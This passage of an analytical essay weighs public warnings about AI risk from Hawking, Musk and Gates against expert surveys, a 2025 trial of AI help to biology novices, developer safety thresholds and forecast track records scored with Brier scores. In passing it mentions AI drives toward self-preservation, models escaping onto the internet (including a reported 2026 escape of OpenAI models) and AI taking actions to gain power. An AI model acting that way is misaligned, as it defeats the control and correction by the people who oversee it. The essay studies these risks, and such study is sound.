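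| Group | Responses | Average probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

Two-thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, and who were probably more interested in superintelligence than most researchers. Without them, the average falls to about 7%. Most of the people at the conferences on general intelligence did technical work, so the difference is not simply between philosophers and engineers. But they belonged to a minority who thought the field should be trying to build human-level AI.

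The most-cited authors provide the best check on Hawking's warning, though only 29 of them answered. They gave good outcomes a combined probability of 60% and bad ones 21%, including the 8% for catastrophe. They were much more hopeful than the headlines about Hawking would suggest. But they did not dismiss extinction, and a probability of 8% is compatible with Hawking's statement that AI "could spell the end of the human race."

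The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* that even a much smaller number would be enough. The worse a possible disaster is, he writes, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation as a very crude standard, with about one serious accident in ten million flights. By that standard, dismissing the risk from AI requires far better evidence than investigating it does.

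Price, who had helped to lead two Cambridge centres that study such risks, is right that the burden of proof is unequal. But his rule supports investigating a danger, not believing whoever announces it. Countless disasters are also imaginable, and all of them would clear a low enough bar. It is still necessary to judge who understands the subject, and Price himself recommends listening to experts as far as one can tell who they are.

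### Why experts disagree

That is hard here because the experts disagree so widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is close to zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience of AI to investigate the reasons for such differences.

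Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some participants saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks were generally overstated. Some participants must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible because people can exaggerate a real risk.

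Many participants in Field's survey knew little about safety research. Field asked about *instrumental convergence*, the technical name for Omohundro's idea. Only 21% said they knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Some may have known the idea but not the term. Even so, Hawking had explained it clearly to Reddit users ten years earlier, so on this narrow point he was better informed than many AI researchers.

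Participants who were familiar with safety research tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the other participants. The safety researchers, however, knew less about some standard machine-learning concepts.

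Field suggests that some scepticism comes from ignorance of the safety literature rather than disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When Field had participants read short passages, including one by Russell, their opinions hardly changed.

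The sample has problems too. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten responded. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Still, his results help explain why critics and supporters of Hawking and Musk could both claim to have the experts on their side, since the two groups had different experts in mind.

### Can AI already help a bioterrorist kill millions?

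Gates made his most alarming claims in late September 2026. He told NBC that AI was powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths". *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that, in his interview with Klein two days later, he said AI could already "empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions". He considered this a more urgent danger than AI escaping human control.

Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reported Gates as saying that AI had crossed the threshold "early this year". His reason was that small groups with the latest AI tools could now design a new pathogen, which previously only nation states could do.

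Gates had been less definite before. According to GeekWire, he wrote in a January letter that terrorists designing a biological weapon with open-source AI would be a greater danger than a natural pandemic. In the August essay quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that AI "will also make it easier to design a deadly new disease". Both statements are about the future. If AI had crossed the threshold early in the year, Gates either had not realised it by August or chose milder words in writing than he later used in conversation.

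Gates has more relevant experience here than Musk or Hawking had. He warned in 2015 that the world was unprepared for a fast-spreading epidemic, wrote a book on preventing the next pandemic, and has funded vaccine work for decades. He can probably talk to virologists much as Collins talked to physicists. But he isn't a virologist, and his skill as a programmer doesn't help him judge whether a terrorist could make a virus.

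To kill on this scale, a group would have to choose or design a pathogen, obtain materials, produce it in a laboratory and spread it. Gates's reason for the claim concerns the design, while the best public experiment concerns the laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt tasks similar to those involved in making a virus. They randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use only the ordinary internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters turned off. Participants received no instruction in how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

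Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), but that difference could also be due to chance. Both groups said YouTube had been their most helpful resource. Even biologists and experienced forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did, predicting that it would raise the completion rate from 12% to 27%.

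This result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anybody into a virologist in the summer of 2025, but it does not refute what Gates said about 2026.

The most obvious difference is in the models. The trial ended in August 2025, developers have released much more capable systems since then, and Gates dated the change to early 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

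The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect on an outcome this rare. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, Hong and colleagues would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

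The participants were beginners working alone, whereas Gates spoke of small groups. AI might help a trained biologist more, because she could ask better questions and notice when the answers were wrong. The trial also did not test whether AI can design a new pathogen, the ability that worried Gates.

The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a terrorist, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and could work on each task separately. Even someone who completed every task would have been a long way from killing anybody. A design for a virus worse than smallpox is harmless until someone can make it, a step Gates passes over quickly. The trial suggests that making it takes practical skill that chatbots were not good at teaching in 2025.

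Developers' own assessments are more recent. Anthropic uses a lower threshold for models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for models that could help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that the newer and stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

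These judgments partly support Gates. Anthropic took precautions because its model might help someone make known weapons, but that does not prove a terrorist could succeed. Designing something worse than smallpox is closer to the higher threshold, and six weeks after Gates spoke, Anthropic thought its model had not reached that threshold. An independent test would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in a favourable answer. Anthropic also judged only its own models, while Gates was particularly worried about open-source models, because anyone can switch off their monitoring.

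Gates complained in the same interview that Anthropic had set its filters too high, so that people with questions about cancer got a weaker model. He can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and still think a particular safeguard is poorly targeted. But his complaint shows that precautions can make AI less useful, so it matters whether the threshold he described is real.

The public evidence shows at most that current AI may give useful help to people who already have some skill and equipment. That is a good reason for the monitoring Gates wants. The evidence does not show that a small group can now use AI to kill hundreds of millions of people, so he should have presented this as a serious possibility rather than a fact.

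### Being right and being in a position to know

Being right is different from having good grounds for a claim, and a speaker's credentials are mainly evidence of good grounds. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic next year, many people would say that Gates had known, though he might only have made a lucky guess.

In July 2023 Gates dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, according to Fortune (2023), and wrote that the risks were real but manageable. By then he had worked with OpenAI for seven years and had seen its best model pass his biology exam. He was about as well placed to judge AI in 2023 as in 2026, yet he reached very different conclusions. Both may have been reasonable at the time, because the technology had changed so much. But someone who believed him only because of who he was would have had to change their mind when he did.

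Hawking, by contrast, was poorly placed to know how close anyone was to full AI, but he did not claim to know. The strength of his argument about self-improvement, which Good had made earlier, does not depend on what Hawking understood about neural networks. Critics who pointed to his lack of training showed that people should not defer to him, but they still had to answer the argument.

Credentials matter most when a speaker asks people to trust something they cannot see. Musk did this in 2014, when he said that only people with exposure to DeepMind knew how fast AI was moving, and in 2017, when he told the governors about his access to the most advanced systems. Gates did it when he said that AI had crossed a threshold. It is reasonable to ask such speakers who told them, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone independent has checked the claim. Researchers could check much of Gates's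 claim by repeating the 2025 trial with current models, more participants and some trained biologists.

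## How have their predictions held up?

Musk is the only one of the three men who has often given dates, and the two clear dates that have passed were both too early. Hawking gave almost none. Gates has more often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Sceptics who thought the danger was decades or centuries away could still be right, but AI has already done some mathematics that most AI researchers did not expect until the 2050s.

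A prediction can be judged right or wrong only if it specifies a recognisable event and a deadline that has passed. Public figures have made very few such predictions about AI, and nearly all of them concern what AI can do rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe.

### Musk's dates

Musk made his first dated prediction in November 2014, in a comment on the website Edge that mentioned DeepMind. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," he wrote, with ten years as the outer limit. The comment soon disappeared, but copies survive in *Musk on AGI timeframes*, a discussion on LessWrong, and in SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*. The SlashGear copy says "artificial general intelligence" where the LessWrong copy says "artificial intelligence", and the article reports that Musk had meant the comment to be private. Some LessWrong readers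 suspected a hoax, but International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that his spokespeople had confirmed the comment.

Strictly speaking, Musk predicted a risk, and a risk can exist for ten years without anything going wrong. One LessWrong reader would have counted bots eliminating a tenth of all jobs and causing unrest as fulfilling the prediction. The Daily Mail ran a headline about robots killing everyone within five years. Musk then wrote that AI companies hoped to stop bad "digital superintelligences" from escaping into the internet, so he probably had something like that in mind.

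On that reading he was wrong, because nothing similar had happened by November 2024, his outer limit. But just 20 months later, in July 2026, the escape of OpenAI's models became known. Those models were not superintelligences, but Musk predicted the kind of accident better than its date.

Elon Musk's later predictions belong in a separate group because he made them after co-founding OpenAI. In 2020 and 2022, he had left OpenAI and not yet founded xAI, although Tesla was developing driving software.

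| Date | Musk's prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in under five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| May 2022 | Would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
| March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human "next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2026 | Humans no longer in control in ten years | 2036 | Open |

Musk gave the 2020 date to The New York Times and said he expected things to get "unstable or weird" by then, a much milder prediction than extinction. He gave the 2024 date when he was running xAI and needed to attract investors.

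AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also marks the 2024 prediction as missed. This small site had settled only five forecasts by September 2026, and four of them had failed, including one each from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. It does not distinguish near misses from wide ones. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 came true at his own company about nine months late, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026).

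Whether AI has since become smarter than any human depends on the task. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1991 (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). A month later the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Musk did not define "smarter", but if he meant better than a capable person at nearly everything, AI still falls short almost a year after his deadline.

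### What Hawking and Gates committed themselves to

Hawking's best-known claims about AI have no date, and several are conditional. In 2014 he warned on the BBC about what "full" AI could do if people developed it. Nobody has yet built a machine that clearly meets that description, so events since then can't show whether he was right. He later said AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Only an outcome between those extremes would prove him wrong, and he set no deadline.

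In May 2015 Hawking told a conference in London that computers would overtake humans within 100 years, a prediction that cannot be proved wrong until 2115. Such a long time frame was sensible, since he had no special knowledge of the timing, but it also means that nobody can use his record to decide how far to trust his warnings.

Gates is harder to classify. In January 2015 he expected AI to become a concern in a few decades. In July 2023, as Osmonbekov recalled, he wrote that "the risks of AI are real but manageable". By September 2026 he was calling AI the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near, mainly because of bioterrorism.

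Gates's 2023 judgement that AI's risks are manageable has not failed, because risks can be manageable even when people manage them badly, and he still thinks monitoring and regulation would help. His 2015 forecast is easier to test, but the result depends on what he meant by "concern". If he included misuse, then by his own account the danger arrived in less than 12 years, much sooner than he expected. If he meant only machines escaping human control, the forecast is still open, since he considers that a longer-term risk than misuse.

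Gates was most clearly wrong about the biology exam, which OpenAI's model passed years before he expected. Musk's mistake was to expect progress too early.

### The sceptics by the same rule

In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". The following month, Tony Cohn of Leeds said that full AI was many decades away. Byron Reese said in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019* that the kind of AI people see in films was "a century or more away". Not enough time has passed to tell whether any of the three was right.

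Sceptics have an advantage over Musk because their predictions cover longer periods. A prediction that something will happen within five years has clearly failed by year six if it hasn't happened, while a prediction that it will take at least a century can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until the century is over. It would therefore be unfair to count Musk's misses and credit Brooks with a success after only 12 years.

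In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next ten years, about two-thirds chose more than 25 years, and a quarter said never. Superintelligence has not arrived in the ten years since, so they were right about the only deadline reached so far. In 2014 a LessWrong reader with a technical background in AI wrote that nothing from DeepMind would escape onto the internet any time soon, and he was also right, at least for Musk's ten years.

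In August 2025, David Sacks wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models were performing about equally well and none had pulled ahead by improving itself. This was a fair description of the market that summer. But most of the people he was criticising had not said when a model would pull ahead in this way, so the fact that none had done so by 2025 did not refute them.

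A long wait for human-level AI would have been consistent with what some of the most worried people expected. In a World Economic Forum article of December 2014, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that he and Nick Bostrom both expected it later than AI scientists did. Musk's five-year date did not come from Bostrom. Muehlhauser and Bostrom wanted research to begin early because they thought that work would take decades.

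### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers' forecasts provide a comparison for judging whether the public figures did unusually badly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported a 2016 survey that asked 352 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported two later rounds, with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

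| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of AI beating humans at every task | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% |

The expected date barely moved in six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a separate survey in 2019, also gave 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 had pushed their date back by 14 years, though this could have been chance. After those six years, the expected date came forward by 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in the full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* it reports that they expect advanced AI "sooner than we thought".

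The individual dates are unreliable. In 2023, researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% answered 17 years on average, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date moved to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that combining such answers into one curve takes several judgement calls. The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more trustworthy than the date 2047, because the two surveys used almost identical questions and methods.

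Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to check. The dates below come from the 2016 survey.

| Achievement | Expected (50% chance) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by then |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | DeepMind's program beat professionals in 2019, but from game data, not video |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About three years early, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
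| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, including choosing them | 2059 | The proofs came over 30 years early; choosing the theorems is less clear |

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The best human score was 90. A year later AI was solving problems that no human had solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

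Even researchers surveyed in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem first, three years after the survey.

The researchers' predicted dates were much too late for mathematics, somewhat late for writing and too early for laundry. Musk's dates for AI surpassing humans in general were too early, but his belief that most people underestimated the pace of AI looks more plausible than it did in 2014. The public may have predicted better than the experts. AI Impacts reports on a poll that Toby Walsh, an AI professor, ran in early 2017, which asked when there would be a 50% chance that a computer could do most professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts. Neither date has arrived, but experts' estimates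 have since moved towards the public's.

Predictions of when AGI will arrive still vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 from a more recent panel of experts. The panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make the date earlier than it would be if physical work were included.

### How to score a forecast

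A forecaster who says "probably" should lose less for being wrong than one who says "certainly". The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does this by taking the difference between each probability and the outcome, squaring it and averaging the results:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

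Suppose that in 2016 a bold forecaster and a cautious one answered three questions about the end of 2025. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Question | Outcome | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI write a good school essay? | Yes | 95%, scores 0.0025 | 40%, scores 0.36 |
| Will AI match the best Putnam entrants? | Yes | 90%, scores 0.01 | 5%, scores 0.9025 |
| Will AI beat humans at every task? | No | 80%, scores 0.64 | 1%, scores 0.0001 |
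| **Average** | | **0.22** | **0.42** |

The bold forecaster wins easily, but a fourth question could change that, such as whether a robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by the end of 2022. If the bold forecaster said 90% and the cautious one 10%, their averages would become 0.37 and 0.32, and the cautious forecaster would win. With so few questions, the choice of questions can determine who wins.

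Musk's record has this problem and others. His "probably" in 2024 would score 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.81 if he meant 90%, and he did not say which. His predictions also overlap. If AI ever surpasses humans, someone who predicts every few years that it will happen soon will eventually be right, and people may then remember only the last prediction.

A short record also cannot separate skill from luck. Suppose a skilled forecaster gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and a guesser gets half. They are almost equally likely to score two out of three (38.4% for the skilled forecaster and 37.5% for the guesser), but the skilled forecaster is about 300 times as likely to score 24 out of 30. No public figure has made close to 30 clear, dated predictions about AI. Musk's two misses are a good reason to distrust the next date he predicts, but they are weak evidence about his judgement on other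 questions.

Predictions are easier to check when people give numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked forecasts of AI performance on five tests during 2025, including tests of AI research skills, and found the median forecasts mostly accurate. Three-quarters of the same forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that superhuman AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their accuracy on the tests is a much stronger reason to trust their forecasts of the next year's tests than to trust their fears about superhuman AI.

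### Does faster progress make catastrophe more likely?

AI researchers did not treat faster progress as evidence of greater danger. Between 2022 and 2023, they moved their forecast for when AI will beat humans at every task 13 years earlier, but their average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%. The proof of a famous conjecture shows that AI is more capable than most people expected, but not that its aims will conflict with human ones.

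Faster progress could still matter because it leaves less time for safety research. If Muehlhauser was right that that research needed several decades, 2047 is a more worrying date than 2061.

The probabilities of catastrophe are even less reliable than the dates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports answers to three versions of the question. In one, researchers gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. In another, different researchers gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because a failure of control is only one way in which AI could cause that outcome.

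Donors worried about AI also paid for these surveys. Open Philanthropy supported all three rounds, FLI supported the first, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the later two. Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. But the invitations did not mention catastrophe, and about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a sample dominated by people already worried about AI cannot explain the results.

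Scoring forecasts of extinction will not soon show whose were more accurate. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, the first forecast would have a Brier score of 0.0009 and the second about 0.00001, a tiny difference even though the experts' estimate was about eight times higher.

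Predictions about the steps towards a catastrophe will be more useful because people can check them earlier. In the 2023 survey, 61% of researchers thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Researchers also rated the chance that at least some leading systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median researcher put only one trait, "take actions to attain power", below an even chance.
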